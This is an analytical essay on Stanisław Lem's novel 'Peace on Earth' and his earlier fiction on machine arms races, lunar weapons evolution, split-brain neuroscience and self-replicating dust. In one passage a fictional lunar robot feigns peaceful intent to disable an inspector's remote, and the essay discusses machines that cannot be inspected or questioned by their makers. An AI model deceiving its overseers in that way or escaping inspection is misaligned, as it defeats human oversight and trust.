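# Stanisław Lem's "Peace on Earth": an arms race handed to machines on the Moon

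## Lem's earlier writing on arms races and evolving machines, 1959 to 1983

*Peace on Earth* (*Pokój na Ziemi*) is a science-fiction novel that the Polish writer Stanisław Lem finished in 1984. It came out in Swedish in 1985, in Polish in 1987 and in English in 1994. The great powers have moved their arms race to the Moon, where machines develop the weapons with no people present, and the space traveller Ijon Tichy goes there to find out what has happened. Many of the ideas behind this plot had already appeared across three of Lem's earlier works.

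Lem (1921–2006) grew up in a Jewish family in Lwów, Poland (now Lviv, Ukraine). The Nazi occupation interrupted his medical studies. He survived it under false papers, working as a car mechanic and welder, while most of his family died in the Holocaust, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Lem, Stanisław*. After the war he settled in Kraków and began to publish fiction. When Soviet censorship loosened in the 1950s, he obtained Western books on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Konior writes in *Existential Technologies* that this reading made possible *Summa Technologiae* (1964), Lem's long work of futurology, which treats technology as a second evolution alongside the biological one. Lem was impressed by how much biological evolution achieves without a mind. He wrote of nature's genetic language that "by creating everything, it understands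 nothing", and he thought this ignorance more efficient than human wisdom.

Tichy narrates a long run of comic space stories, many of them in *The Star Diaries* (1957). The comedy makes it hard to know how literally to take the machines in a Tichy book. In *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts* (1986), a written interview with Csicsery-Ronay, Lem said that he kept the inventions he thought unrealizable for his satires and left them out of his serious novels, but that he had started mixing the two from the 1960s on.

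In the nuclear arms race of Lem's time, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on mutual assured destruction. Each deployed enough weapons to ensure that a country launching a nuclear strike would itself perish, as the Center for History and New Media explains. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), delivered on 23 March, President Reagan granted that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades, but asked scientists for a means of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", as quoted by the Nuclear Museum. The plan, soon nicknamed "Star Wars", was to shoot down missiles before they landed. Such a shield weakens deterrence, because a country that can stop a retaliatory strike no longer has to fear it, and its rival then has a reason to build more missiles or a shield of its own. Lem told Csicsery-Ronay that East-West antagonism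 and Star Wars had probably pushed him back toward novels with plots in the 1980s, though he called this only a hypothesis. They can't have given him the underlying idea, which he had put into a novel 24 years before Reagan's speech.

### Two giant brains, then a cloud of flies

That novel was *The Investigation* (1959), a detective story in which one character reasons about where an arms race leads. Weapons improve until they reach their limit, he says, leaving only the brain that gives the orders to improve. Human brains can't be perfected, so each side builds an automated headquarters. A chess computer that calculates ten moves ahead will always beat one that calculates eight or nine, and calculating further takes a bigger machine, so the machines grow. They also need more and more information about the society they defend, and they gain influence over all of it, from steel production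 to the style of infantry uniforms. The other side may gain a lead while a parliament debates its machine's requirements, so parliaments eventually have to give up such decisions. There will be two growing brains, one on each side of the ocean, and his listener concludes that people will be pawns "in an eternal game by two mechanical players".

In this account, people hand power to machines without wanting to, and the machines do not seize it. Each concession seems prudent at the time because the other side could exploit any delay. The comparison with chess is less convincing. Looking further ahead reliably helps in chess because the rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board. War has neither feature, and Lem later abandoned the assumption that the bigger brain wins.

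He had already begun to do so in *The Invincible* (1964). A heavily armed starship of that name lands on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to its sister ship. Dr. Lauda, one of the scientists aboard, hypothesizes that an alien ship came down there millions of years ago, that its living crew died, and that its automata carried on, competing with the native life and with one another. Lem calls this necroevolution, evolution by selection among non-living machines. The victors in the air are swarms of tiny metal "flies". Each fly is harmless alone, but a cloud of them generates electromagnetic fields strong enough to wipe a person's memory, leaving the men it attacks as helpless as infants.

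In *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, the critic N. Katherine Hayles (2020), who wrote the foreword to a 2020 edition of the novel, attributes the victory of the small, stupid machines to their energy supply. The automata came to run on sunlight, and smaller machines need less of it, so selection favoured small bodies that worked together over large ones that thought. Later research supports the part about working together. Hayles notes that in computer simulations of flocks and shoals, each animal responds only to its four or five nearest neighbours, under rules that take a few lines of code, and the group still moves in complicated ways. Lem explains much less about how the machines build altered copies of themselves. They could not evolve without that step, and he more or less stipulates it.

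The swarm reacts without planning, yet the crew's escalating attacks fail because the crew could destroy it only by wrecking the planet. The humans finally give up and prepare to leave. The navigator, Rohan, who has walked among the machines looking for missing men, concludes that "not everything everywhere is for us". They can leave because the war on Regis III was someone else's and ended long ago. Lem had not yet asked what happens when the same selection starts on Earth between two states that still fear each other.

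### "The Upside-Down Evolution"

Lem (1983), *Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century*, is a review of a book that does not exist. Lem poses as a man who has borrowed a military history printed in 2105 and is passing on its contents as science fiction, since nobody takes science fiction seriously. Catherine S. Leach's English translation appeared under the subtitle "The Upside-Down Evolution" in *One Human Minute* (1986), a collection of three such reviews. Although the borrowed book is a joke, Lem told Csicsery-Ronay that his invented reviews of these years, including this one, were "entirely serious".

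The history opens with the nuclear stand-off. War became more likely whenever one side pulled ahead, so the rational policy would have been to keep the two sides level under international supervision. Years of talks failed to achieve this, partly because of the old habit of calling for peace while preparing for war, and partly because every possible improvement in technology was made on the principle "If we don't do it, they will". Engineers hardened missile silos, so other engineers made missiles more accurate. Satellites went up to spot launches, and killer satellites followed to blind them. American diplomacy in 1983 offers a fair example of that principle. According to the Nuclear Museum, Secretary of State George Shultz told the Soviet ambassador that Star Wars was a research effort and that Washington knew the Soviets were pursuing such efforts too.

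All this spending bought no security, Lem argues, and one reason is complexity. A system with more parts has more ways to break. His example is a machine with a million elements, each of which fails one time in a million, and he says that its breakdown is certain. That is not quite right. If the parts fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in a single run is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

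which leaves a 37% chance that everything works. Over five runs the chance of a failure somewhere rises to about 99%. "Certain" is therefore a fair word for a machine that runs again and again, like a warning system on permanent alert, and too strong for one that runs once, like a full nuclear exchange.

Engineers usually address this problem by adding spares. If every part in Lem's machine had an independent backup, and a breakdown required both to fail, the same arithmetic would put the odds of a breakdown at about one in a million. Lem knew this and mentions the space shuttle's duplicate computers. He objects that a craft on a long voyage might need fifty of them, settling disagreements by vote, and would end up with contradictory plans, like a quarrelsome parliament. This is more a quip than a proof, but his point about testing is stronger. Spares protect against faults that strike one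 part at a time. Engineers find faults that strike several parts at once through trial runs, but no manoeuvre or simulation can reproduce a global nuclear war, so the system's first real test would come when it was used.

Speed makes things worse because it leaves no time to repair mistakes. A general can retreat or send in reserves when hours and miles separate victory from defeat, but not when the margin is a billionth of a second, and chance then decides the outcome. Two sides that each buy faster weapons to gain control over the result therefore end up with less control over it. Lem's appeal to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle here is bad physics, since ordinary electrical noise in the circuits would swamp any quantum effect at that timescale, but his argument doesn't need it.

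Lem also explains the move to unmanned armies by cost. In his account, a First World War aeroplane cost about as much as a good car, a comparable one in the Second World War cost as much as thirty cars, and by the end of the century a bomber cost hundreds of millions of dollars. On that trend, each superpower could expect to afford only twenty to twenty-five new aircraft over the following eighty years. Designs also went out of date before factories could build them, so planners would have had to think a quarter of a century ahead and predict discoveries no one had made. Computing, by contrast, became almost free. In Lem's future, engineered bacteria grow circuits smaller than a fly's egg, and a handful of them costs no more than a handful of corn. Armies began to do without people when the rising price of heavy weapons crossed the falling price of machine control.

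They did it with artificial instinct, Lem's term for simple built-in behaviour that makes a machine effective without human-like thought, rather than by building artificial soldiers with human minds. Lem writes that the experts of 2040 were amazed that their predecessors had struggled so long to imitate the brain, when 97.8 percent of jobs call for no intelligence. Those jobs require a grasp of the situation, skill, care and enterprise, all of which insects have. He describes a wasp that paralyses a cricket without killing it, digs a burrow, goes in to check for damp and ants, and only then drags the cricket inside and lays an egg in it. Such a wasp may have enough nerve tissue to drive a truck to a distant city, but evolution wired it for other work.

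He says instinct is easier to make than intelligence, and offers as "clear proof" that it appeared almost a billion years earlier. That is decent evidence of what blind selection finds first, but weaker evidence of what engineers will find easy, since they don't have to follow the same route. The mock-precise 97.8 percent proves nothing. The military version of the claim is stronger because it is narrower. A front-line soldier has a limited set of tasks, and intelligence can interfere with them because a person wants to live, whereas a bee will sting to defend the hive even though stinging kills it.

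Lem uses palaeontology to explain why the new weapons are small. Sixty-five million years ago, a meteorite some ten kilometres across threw up enough dust to stop photosynthesis for months. The dinosaurs died out, but at least 700,000 of roughly 750,000 insect species survived. He concludes that the more destructive the force, the smaller a thing must be to survive it, and he applies this rule to the atomic bomb. An army that expects nuclear attack has to scatter, and nobody can scatter or shrink a human being. So the armies of the mid-century consist of "synsects", synthetic insects that can burrow underground before a blast and crawl out afterwards to keep fighting.

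Some of these armies move in swarms, like locusts. They are fully autonomous weapons. Once switched on, they select and attack targets without further human action, and they need no link to a headquarters that a bomb might destroy. A nuclear strike on the swarm opens a hole that soon fills again. Other armies travel as scattered particles and assemble only at the target. Lem's simplest example is an atomic weapon that drifts toward a city as a thin haze of uranium or plutonium, indistinguishable from fog, and reaches critical mass on arrival. Tanks and guns are useless against either kind of army, and Lem compares a soldier facing them to a doctor fighting cholera with a revolver.

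He calls this an upside-down evolution because life began with microscopic organisms and developed into large, clever ones, while weapons go from large and clever to tiny, simple and numerous. People design the first micro-weapons. Non-living designers later take over, inventing new models, testing them in combat and sending them to mass production. By then each army resembles an ecosystem, and a university's combined wisdom would not be enough to understand it, "even for a mere inspection". The generals lose their jobs, and the politicians do little better, since each party now has a main computer and campaigns on its quality. This is the earlier prediction from *The Investigation*, except that the machines that do the fighting have almost no brains, so there is no mastermind to bargain with or switch off.

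In the closing part, attacks can no longer be told apart from accidents or natural disasters. Rain corrodes roads and factory roofs, and no one can establish whether pollution or an enemy caused it. Cattle sicken. A hurricane that hits the coast may be ordinary weather or the work of virus-sized agents steering the ocean air. Investigators can't question the synsects, which are mute. Some governments stage disasters on their own soil and make them look like sabotage, so that their citizens will blame the enemy. Military academies teach "cryptocryptics", the secret use of weapons so secret that they pass for acts of nature. This is a serious problem for deterrence, because a threat to retaliate works only if the victim can tell that an attack has happened and who made it. Without that knowledge, mutual assured destruction can't work, but the suspicion that drove the arms race remains.

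Lem blames that suspicion rather than the usual culprits, such as generals and corporations. Investment in new weapons came from "the ever-growing fear that someone else would be first". He told Csicsery-Ronay much the same about the real world, saying that without trust, each side does all it can to avoid being overtaken, and technology cannot be frozen at any stage. In the essay, this defeats diplomacy in two ways. An offer to give up a weapon only persuades the other side that you have a newer one. And if negotiators take longer to agree than engineers take to invent, every treaty is obsolete on the day it is signed, like a ban on Greek fire agreed just as gunpowder appeared. Lem's narrator claims to have seen a mathematical proof that disarmament is impossible, but he never gives it. The argument about speed doesn't establish this, because it applies only to treaties that list particular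 weapons. A treaty covering all weapons, whatever their design, would not go out of date in the same way.

Lem ends the essay by mentioning such a treaty, but puts off describing it. He writes that at the end of the twenty-first century the powers had to accept a new type of agreement, which freed the Earth from one technological trap and led it into another. He describes the agreement in *Peace on Earth*. In chapter 2, Tichy comes home to find a book on the "unhumanization" of weapons by Meslant, whose name is an anagram of Stan Lem. The text he reads is the 1983 essay, shortened and slightly altered (the Second World War aeroplane now costs twenty cars), with a new last page on the agreement that sent the weapons to the Moon.

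## The treaty that moves the arms race to the Moon

*Peace on Earth* came out in Polish three years after Lem finished it. The Swedish edition, *Fred på jorden*, appeared first, according to *Revision #42998* (Goldilox, 2020), an entry in the open book catalogue BookBrainz. Hubert Schumann's German translation followed in 1986. The Kraków publisher Wydawnictwo Literackie published the Polish original, *Pokój na ziemi*, in 1987. Harcourt Brace published the English translation, by Elinor Ford with Michael Kandel, in 1994, nearly three years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

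### What the states agree to

Tichy has just read in Meslant's book that engineers invent weapons faster than diplomats can ban them. To get around this problem, the states stop negotiating over particular weapons and agree to move all of them to the Moon, along with the work of improving them. The Lunar Agency, an international body, ships the arsenals there. Weapons are then illegal everywhere on Earth, an arrangement that Publishers Weekly's *Peace on Earth*, a review of the English edition, calls "a kind of super-detente".

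The blog post *Review of Peace on Earth by Stanislaw Lem* (2016) explains that each state receives a sector of the Moon in proportion to its size on Earth. The Moon's surface is about a quarter as large as the Earth's land, so each sector would be about a quarter the size of its country. In Lem's day the Soviet Union would have had about 5.7 million square kilometres and the United States about 2.4 million. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for a state's wealth, population or number of warheads. The difference in sector size matters less if the weapons shrink to the size of insects, as Meslant expects.

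No people may live or work in the sectors. Machines do the research and manufacturing, and security systems keep humans away from what the machines make. States may not supervise the work remotely either. In a Goodreads review of the novel, Rafo Zarbabyan mentions a Geneva convention under which no country may know what is happening on the Moon. The Lunar Agency must keep every nation ignorant of the progress of even its own weapons, according to James Schellenberg's 1999 review in *Challenging Destiny*.

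A state may call its weapons back to Earth only if war threatens. John Jr., another reviewer on Goodreads, says the nations have "neither disarmed nor not disarmed", and compares them to someone who swears off drinking but leaves a bottle hidden in a bookshelf.

The right of recall preserves deterrence. An arsenal on the Moon would survive a surprise attack on the country that owns it, much as missile submarines do, so an attacker would still have to expect retaliation. That retaliation would also be slower. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour, while the Apollo astronauts needed about three days to reach the Moon. If the weapons take anything like that long to come down, a government that misreads a radar screen has time to discover its mistake. This is an improvement on the stand-off in "The Upside-Down Evolution", where machines fight too fast for anyone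 to correct an error. But recall is dangerous once one state uses it, because every other state is unarmed and has to recall its own weapons at once. A false rumour of a recall could have the same effect.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which both superpowers joined, forbids nearly every part of this scheme. Article IV reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes, prohibits military bases, manoeuvres and "the testing of any type of weapons" there, and bars states from installing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. Article II rules out national appropriation of the Moon, including by use or occupation, so exclusive national sectors would almost certainly break it even if they stood empty. Lem's agreement is even further from Article XII, which opens stations and equipment on the Moon to representatives of other states, given reciprocity and reasonable notice. The treaty's drafters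 relied on these visits to keep the Moon free of weapons, whereas Lem's diplomats ban visits in order to keep the Earth disarmed. The drafters had the easier task, because nobody had weapons on the Moon to give up. Lem's powers would have to amend the 1967 treaty or leave it, which Article XVI allows at a year's notice.

For a time the arrangement works, and the Earth grows rich. John Jr. quotes a late passage in the novel about the results. Illiteracy spreads because a thumbprint replaces the signature on a cheque. Doctors lose their profession to computers, which diagnose better and "were much more patient with patients". Most developed countries stop requiring children to go to school. He concludes that Lem thinks a lack of conflict leads to stagnation. The passage is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because Lem blames automation as well as peace, and the treaty did not cause computers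 to replace doctors.

### How the weapons evolve

Each state sets up a simulated evolution in its own sector and then leaves it to run, according to TV Tropes' fan-written guide, *Peace on Earth*. The states supply the starting weapons and software but have no say in what follows. In this kind of process, software generates many variants of a design, tests them against simulated opponents, and bases the next batch on the winners. Nobody has to understand why a design wins, and after enough rounds perhaps nobody could. In Robohub's *Peace on Earth (1987)* (2022), the roboticist Robin Murphy describes the robots as using simulations and machine learning to improve on conventional warfare or find alternatives to it.

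The resulting weapons resemble the micro-weapons in Lem's earlier essay. Kirkus Reviews (1994) describes them as miniaturized, self-replicating and equipped with artificial instincts. The story depends on such swarms being possible, but Lem doesn't show that they are. Murphy objects that he "hand waves over limiting factors such as power and communication". Power is a particular difficulty on the Moon, where a night lasts about two weeks and a solar-powered machine must either store a lot of energy or stop.

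The selection itself is easier to believe in, but unlike natural selection, which tests animals in the real world, it tests simulated weapons only against an opponent that somebody has programmed. If that opponent is unrealistic, the process will produce weapons that are excellent at beating it but may fail against a real one.

In the first chapter of Lem's *Frieden auf Erden*, the German edition, Tichy tells a neurologist about a new weapon that the robots were testing on the Moon. It uses ultrasound to disconnect the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, in every soldier of an attacking army. The soldiers fall down paralysed, but nobody dies. Tichy heard this explanation at a centre he isn't allowed to name, and he warns that even this much is uncertain because the robots work in secret. There are no soldiers on the Moon, so the weapon makes sense only if the machines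 are still preparing for a human army of the kind that existed when they left Earth. TV Tropes notes that once the sectors begin to fight each other, the models designed to kill or disable people soon drop out because they have no targets. After that, weapons that can beat other machines do well.

According to Kirkus Reviews, the planners intended all this to produce "a self-adjusting stalemate", in which the other sectors would match any improvement in one sector's weapons and nobody would gain a lasting lead. This requires the machines to respond to their neighbours' advances, which they can't do if the sectors are really sealed. Each sector then develops weapons against its own guesses, and one may pull far ahead by luck. If the sectors do keep pace, information must be leaking between them. A process that rewards winning will tend to favour spying, because a sector that knows what its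 neighbours have built can test its designs against the real weapons.

### Why nobody may look

The treaty hides each state's arsenal from its own government as well as from its rivals. Lem's reason for this follows from his view that the fear of someone else being first drove the arms race. A government that knows it is ahead may be tempted to strike while the lead lasts, and one that knows it is behind will demand a crash programme. If neither knows where it stands, neither has grounds to act. The ban also makes spying on defence ministries on Earth pointless, because they don't have the plans. Generals can't ask parliament for money to close a gap that nobody has measured.

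A serious flaw in the doctrine is that ignorance removes reassurance as well as temptation. The superpowers of Lem's time relied on the opposite principle, that an adversary who could see their weapons was less dangerous than one who had to imagine them. In their 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defence, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check on the other. In December 1987, the same year *Peace on Earth* came out in Poland, they signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles and let each other's inspectors in to count them.

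Even if ignorance does keep the peace, each state has a reason to cheat. A small game shows how strong that reason is, using payoffs invented for illustration, not taken from the novel. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to look secretly at what their own sectors have produced. If neither looks, the peace holds and each gets 3. A state that looks alone learns what it could do in a war and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both look, the old arms race resumes and each gets 2. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

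| | B does not look | B looks |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not look** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A looks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B doesn't look, A gets 4 by looking and 3 by holding back. If B does look, A gets 2 by looking and 1 by holding back. A gets 1 more by looking in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both look and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by leaving the Moon alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

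A penalty can change the outcome. If the Lunar Agency catches a state that looks with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *P*, then looking costs *qP* on average, and it stops being worthwhile only when

*qP* > 1

If the chance of being caught is one in four, the penalty has to exceed 4, which is more than a state could gain from looking. If the chance is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10. It's also hard to say what the penalty would be, because Earth is disarmed and the only weapons the Agency could threaten anyone with are on the Moon.

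Mistakes make enforcement harder. Suppose the Agency also punishes states that have not looked, with probability *f*, because it misreads a malfunction as cheating. Honesty is now risky too, and the condition becomes

(*q* − *f*)*P* > 1

If the Agency catches half the cheats but wrongly accuses four honest states in ten, the penalty must again exceed 10. If it can't tell cheats from honest states, then *q* equals *f* and no penalty will work. The novel's characters face this difficulty with their machines. According to TV Tropes, they can't establish whether a weapons program that breaks the rules has gone wrong by itself or whether its makers programmed it to cheat before it left Earth.

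Fear of an outcome worse than an arms race may not be enough to stop the states from looking. Lem jokes about "sadistics", a branch of game theory that the blog review *Peace on Earth* (2015) describes as dealing with games that end fatally for everyone. This case can be modelled by changing the payoff when both look from 2 to −10. A state that expects its rival to look should now stay away, but a state that expects its rival to stay away should still look. If the two are equally placed and can't coordinate, the equilibrium is for each to look about one time in twelve. Both then look in the same round about once in 144 rounds, so over a hundred rounds the chance of at least one disaster is about 50 per cent.

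Repetition could also deter a state from looking today if it expected its rival to retaliate by looking in every later round. In the original version of the game, this threat is strong enough if each state values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But the threat works only if the rival notices that the state has looked, and the treaty forbids anyone to watch the place where the evidence would be.

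### Silence from the Moon

In the novel, the arrangement fails on the Moon before it fails on Earth. The machines need some freedom to act against intruders in their sectors, and they can't get permission from Earth because the treaty forbids supervision. They need more freedom still to spy on their neighbours and defend against their neighbours' spies. A scout that crosses a border to check for an attack looks like the start of one. In time, the weapons projects of different sectors attack each other. The treaty's right of recall provides for a war between states, but the treaty has no procedure for a war between arsenals whose owners are at peace and don't know about it.

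Murphy writes that after a couple of decades no one on Earth has heard from the robots, and that this was "not unexpected". The silence is useless as evidence, because the Moon would be silent whether everything was going to plan, the machines had destroyed each other, or they were preparing an invasion. People on Earth consider all of these possibilities, and also that the robots have become peaceful. One of the more logical fears Murphy lists is that the winning robots have run out of things to shoot at and are now thinking about the Earth.

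The authorities eventually send probes, which fail to report back. John Jr. says that people begin to suspect that the weapons have become intelligent and joined forces. The lost probes are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because each sector has defences meant to keep anyone from Earth away from the weapons, and these may have stopped the probes as the treaty required. Sending more probes would not settle the question if they all vanished in the same way. Governments also could not prove to their citizens that there was no danger, because they had given up the right to find out when they signed the treaty.

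The right of recall offers no protection against a threat from the Moon. It was meant for quarrels between states, in which each side could count on its own weapons. Because the treaty has disarmed the Earth completely, a state could defend itself only by summoning the machines it was afraid of.

The Lunar Agency must therefore either live with the fear or break its own rule. A single inspection on behalf of every state seems the least bad way to break it, because no state would gain the advantage of looking alone. But this works only if all the states trust both the inspector and whoever receives the report, and according to TV Tropes, nearly everyone at the Agency has a hidden agenda. The Agency sends Ijon Tichy and keeps the mission secret.

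## Tichy's mission, his divided brain and the dust he brings back

The novel opens after the mission, with Tichy back on Earth and on the run. He has a brain injury and can't remember how his trip to the Moon ended. He records much of the earlier story in retrospect, so the reader pieces it together along with him. Chronologically, the story begins with the Lunar Agency needing a way to look into the sectors, where every probe disappears.

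### Remotes on the Moon

The Agency gives Tichy several remotes, robot bodies that he operates from a distance. He wears a suit that senses his movements, and the remote copies them. Radio delay is a good reason to send the operator into space. A signal takes about 1.3 seconds to travel between the Earth and the Moon, so an operator on Earth would see the result of each movement more than two and a half seconds after making it. With that delay, he could drive slowly around rocks but couldn't dodge a weapon. From a ship near the Moon, the delay is too short to notice.

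According to TV Tropes, the remotes transmit temperature and vibration as well as pictures, which Tichy finds uncomfortable. The technology had already caused a crisis on Earth, especially once companies began to sell remotes for sex.

Tichy still has to look after his own body. The Polish cultural site Culture.pl quotes the novel's complaint that science-fiction writers, "being artists", never mention how astronauts relieve themselves. Lem's engineers solve the problem with computer-controlled "defecators". The joke had a serious side for Lem, who told Csicsery-Ronay that he had yet to find a science-fiction story about an astronaut with a stomach ache. He had faced a similar problem himself in 1946, when he travelled from Lwów to Kraków in a railway boxcar and the passengers had to relieve themselves out of the half-open door.

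Tichy starts with humanoid remotes and later replaces them with one that changes shape to suit the structures the lunar machines have built. Its forms include a centaur and a dachshund, which is Murphy's favorite in the review for Robohub. It can change shape because it is a cloud of tiny machines, which can also pass through narrow gaps and rejoin on the other side. Engineers on a disarmed Earth have therefore built a scouting tool that is very nearly the swarm Meslant's book predicted as a weapon. The treaty bans weapons, but such a ban does little to restrict a technology that also has peaceful uses.

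### What he meets in the sectors

The first defence Tichy meets turns an intruder's attack back on the intruder. According to TV Tropes, it had been enough to stop the earlier expeditions. A mirror-like defence could explain those losses without the intelligence that people on Earth had begun to suspect, because it doesn't have to identify the intruder or its weapon. It is also well suited to trapping a scout whose builders expected trouble and armed it.

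Other products of the lunar arms race look to Tichy like animals, though this may only be the closest description he can find. In the Russian sector he meets a fervently patriotic robot. Its makers have had no contact with it for decades and aren't allowed to know that it exists, so its loyalty is probably left over from the original software and has survived because nothing in the sector selected against it.

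A talkative robot tells Tichy that it doesn't want to fight anyone, then disables his remote and cuts it open. The robot could do this without intending to deceive him, just as an anglerfish dangles a lure without any theory of what its prey believes. If friendly talk makes visitors stand still, machines that produce it will capture more of them, and selection will preserve the habit. The talk would then be an artificial instinct that uses language. Inspectors therefore couldn't find out what the machines are doing simply by asking them.

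Tichy eventually lands on the Moon himself. Unlike a remote that stays there, he can bring something home. The treaty banned human visitors to protect secrets, but the ban had also worked as a quarantine. NASA isolated the crew of Apollo 11 for 21 days after their moonwalk in case they had picked up lunar microbes, and dropped the practice after Apollo 14, having found none. The astronauts did bring back dust, which clung to their suits and got into their cabins however hard they brushed.

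Before Tichy gets away, a weapon cuts his corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves that joins the two halves of the brain. The novel calls this a callotomy, and doctors call it a callosotomy. The weapon Tichy describes to his neurologist in the first chapter uses ultrasound, but Kirkus Reviews mentions a tightly focused ray, and Sierra (2021), in *Medical imaginaries and the future horizons of consciousness physiology*, calls it a laser. Both an ultrasound weapon and a laser are hard to believe. Surgeons now treat some tremors by aiming about a thousand weak beams of ultrasound through the skull to heat the single spot where they meet. But sound can't cross a vacuum, so an ultrasound weapon on the airless Moon could not have hit Tichy from a distance. A laser could have reached him, but it would have had to burn through his helmet and skull and cut along the whole corpus callosum, which is about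 ten centimetres long, while he was presumably moving.

### A witness in two halves

Surgeons cut the corpus callosum in some people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. Most of these patients seem normal in conversation. From the early 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga at the California Institute of Technology used the brain's wiring to show what the operation had changed. The left hemisphere controls the right hand and, in most people, speech, and it sees only what lies to the right of the point the eyes are fixed on. The right hemisphere controls the left hand and sees only what lies to the left of that point.

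Suppose a patient stares at a dot while the word "spoon" flashes briefly to its left. The word reaches only the right hemisphere. When the experimenter asks what was there, the patient says "nothing", because the left hemisphere controls speech. Yet the patient's left hand picks out a spoon by touch from a group of objects behind a screen.

According to Sierra, Lem studied Gazzaniga's work closely and based Tichy's predicament on it. Only the silent half of Tichy's brain remembers the end of the mission. Kirkus Reviews adds that his right hemisphere can't read and likes to pinch women's behinds. His hands and legs work against each other, which is less exaggerated than it sounds, since some patients find in the weeks after surgery that one hand unbuttons a shirt as the other buttons it.

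The left hemisphere can also give a false account without knowing it. In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a teenage patient known as P.S. two pictures at once, a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. When they asked him to point to related pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. Asked why, he said at once that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere hadn't seen the snow, so it made up a reason and apparently believed it. An investigator who pressed Tichy for a report might therefore get one that was fluent and sincere but worthless. The half of Tichy that wasn't told also narrates the book, so the same caution applies to it.

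Cutting the corpus callosum would not explain why Tichy's left hemisphere can't remember the Moon. Both hemispheres keep their memories from before the cut, and afterwards both see nearly everything as long as the patient can move their eyes freely. Experimenters have to flash pictures for a fraction of a second to show them to only one hemisphere. Tichy's left hemisphere should therefore remember the Moon about as well as his right does, so the weapon, or something else on the Moon, must also have wiped the memory on one side only. The plot depends more on this second injury than on the first, but the medical literature Lem used describes nothing like it.

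The experts in the novel can't agree on how many people they are dealing with. In a passage that Sierra quotes, some think Tichy is conscious only in the left hemisphere and that the right is "a soulless computer". Others believe he has two consciousnesses, one of which can't speak, and a third group proposes two partly separate selves. The answer affects how they could learn what the right hemisphere knows, because a second consciousness might refuse to answer or lie, while a computer's record would only have to be read. Neuroscientists still disagree about real split-brain patients. Yair Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that two of them could indicate whether and where an object had appeared anywhere in view, equally well by speaking or with either hand. They concluded that the operation divides perception but not consciousness.

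### The contest for his memory

According to Lem.pl, the writer's official site, Tichy has knowledge he is unaware of, and every intelligence service in the world wants it. TV Tropes describes some of his pursuers as worried about what he may have discovered on the Moon, and others as more worried about what he might choose to say instead of the truth.

The second worry is more interesting because a true report would not remove it. Nobody can check what Tichy says without sending another mission. If he announced that one state's sector had pulled far ahead, rival states would have to decide whether to act on the word of a man with brain damage. A false statement could start the same panic as a true one, and whoever controlled Tichy could choose which statement he made.

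Tichy is no safer with his employers than with his enemies. When someone tries to assassinate him, the Lunar Agency turns the attempt to its own advantage. Culture.pl compares him to a hard drive whose code nobody can crack, and suggests that this is probably the only reason he is still alive. If he had come back with a full report, his superiors would have had no further use for him and every reason to keep him quiet. On this plausible reading, Tichy has the same protection that the treaty gave the Earth. Nobody knows whether his memory would help or hurt them, so nobody can be sure they should kill him. He would lose that protection if he found out what he remembers, which he is trying to do.

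His right hemisphere has also been trying to communicate. It keeps sending messages in Morse code, but Tichy fails to notice them even though he is fluent in Morse. With help from his old friend Professor Tarantoga, he finally manages to hold a conversation with himself. Morse suits the purpose because it needs only one moving finger, and the right hemisphere controls the left hand. It is odd that a hemisphere that can't read can spell, though an experienced operator may hear common words as rhythms rather than strings of letters.

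Gazzaniga's group had held a real conversation of this kind by 1977. They asked P.S. questions aloud but flashed the key word only to his right hemisphere, which answered by arranging letter tiles with the left hand. It spelled his name correctly. When they asked what job he wanted, it spelled "automobile race", although his left hemisphere had told them "draughtsman". P.S. was unusual, since few right hemispheres have that much language. But his case shows that the hemisphere that doesn't speak can sometimes answer questions, and can give answers that the speaking hemisphere didn't know.

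### The dust

The lunar dust that Tichy has already brought back to Earth without knowing it matters more than the memories the agents are fighting over. Years of necroevolution have reduced the weapons on the Moon to this dust, whose particles copy themselves and attack information technology. Computers all over the world fail, the information stored in them disappears, and the machinery that depended on them stops.

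The authorities had feared an invasion, and in a sense they get one, but apparently nobody planned it. TV Tropes says that the dust doesn't seem to be sentient. It doesn't affect living things or older technology, and it reproduces only to a limited extent. Its targets reflect its origin on the Moon, where every enemy was a machine run by software, so a weapon that could destroy software would beat all of them. Tichy survives carrying the dust because it evolved where there were no people to fight.

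This doesn't rule out government responsibility, since one of the governments could have hidden instructions in the program that the dust descends from. But no such instructions were necessary, because a mindless process that selects for whatever disables enemy computers will produce something that disables computers wherever it lands.

Even limited reproduction could be enough for a disaster of this kind. If, for illustration, Tichy brought back a thousand grains and the Earth had a hundred million computers, the dust would need to double only 17 times to supply one grain for each. Delivery is harder, since a grain must physically reach its target. Lem's description of the idea suggests a faster route. He told Csicsery-Ronay that the ending had led him to the concept of computer programs "acting as malignant viruses or cancers", and a program can travel along the cables that connect machines.

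Lem thought this ending too fantastic even for a satire, but used it anyway. He then came across articles in *Newsweek* and *Scientific American* about Core War, a game in which two programs share a computer's memory and each tries to make the other crash. He predicted ruefully that no reader would believe he had thought of it first. He said he had worked from an analogy between programs in a computer and genes in a body, and had written without accurate information about AIDS, which was caused by a new virus that spread through dense populations and busy transport links. Others were reaching the idea through technical work. In late 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student in California, tested a self-copying program on a university computer. It gained complete control in under an hour in each of five trials.

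The damage is severe because people had handed so much over to computers during the peace. A thumbprint, for example, is useless as a signature when the machine that reads it no longer works. People who had kept their older tools and skills would have lost much less.

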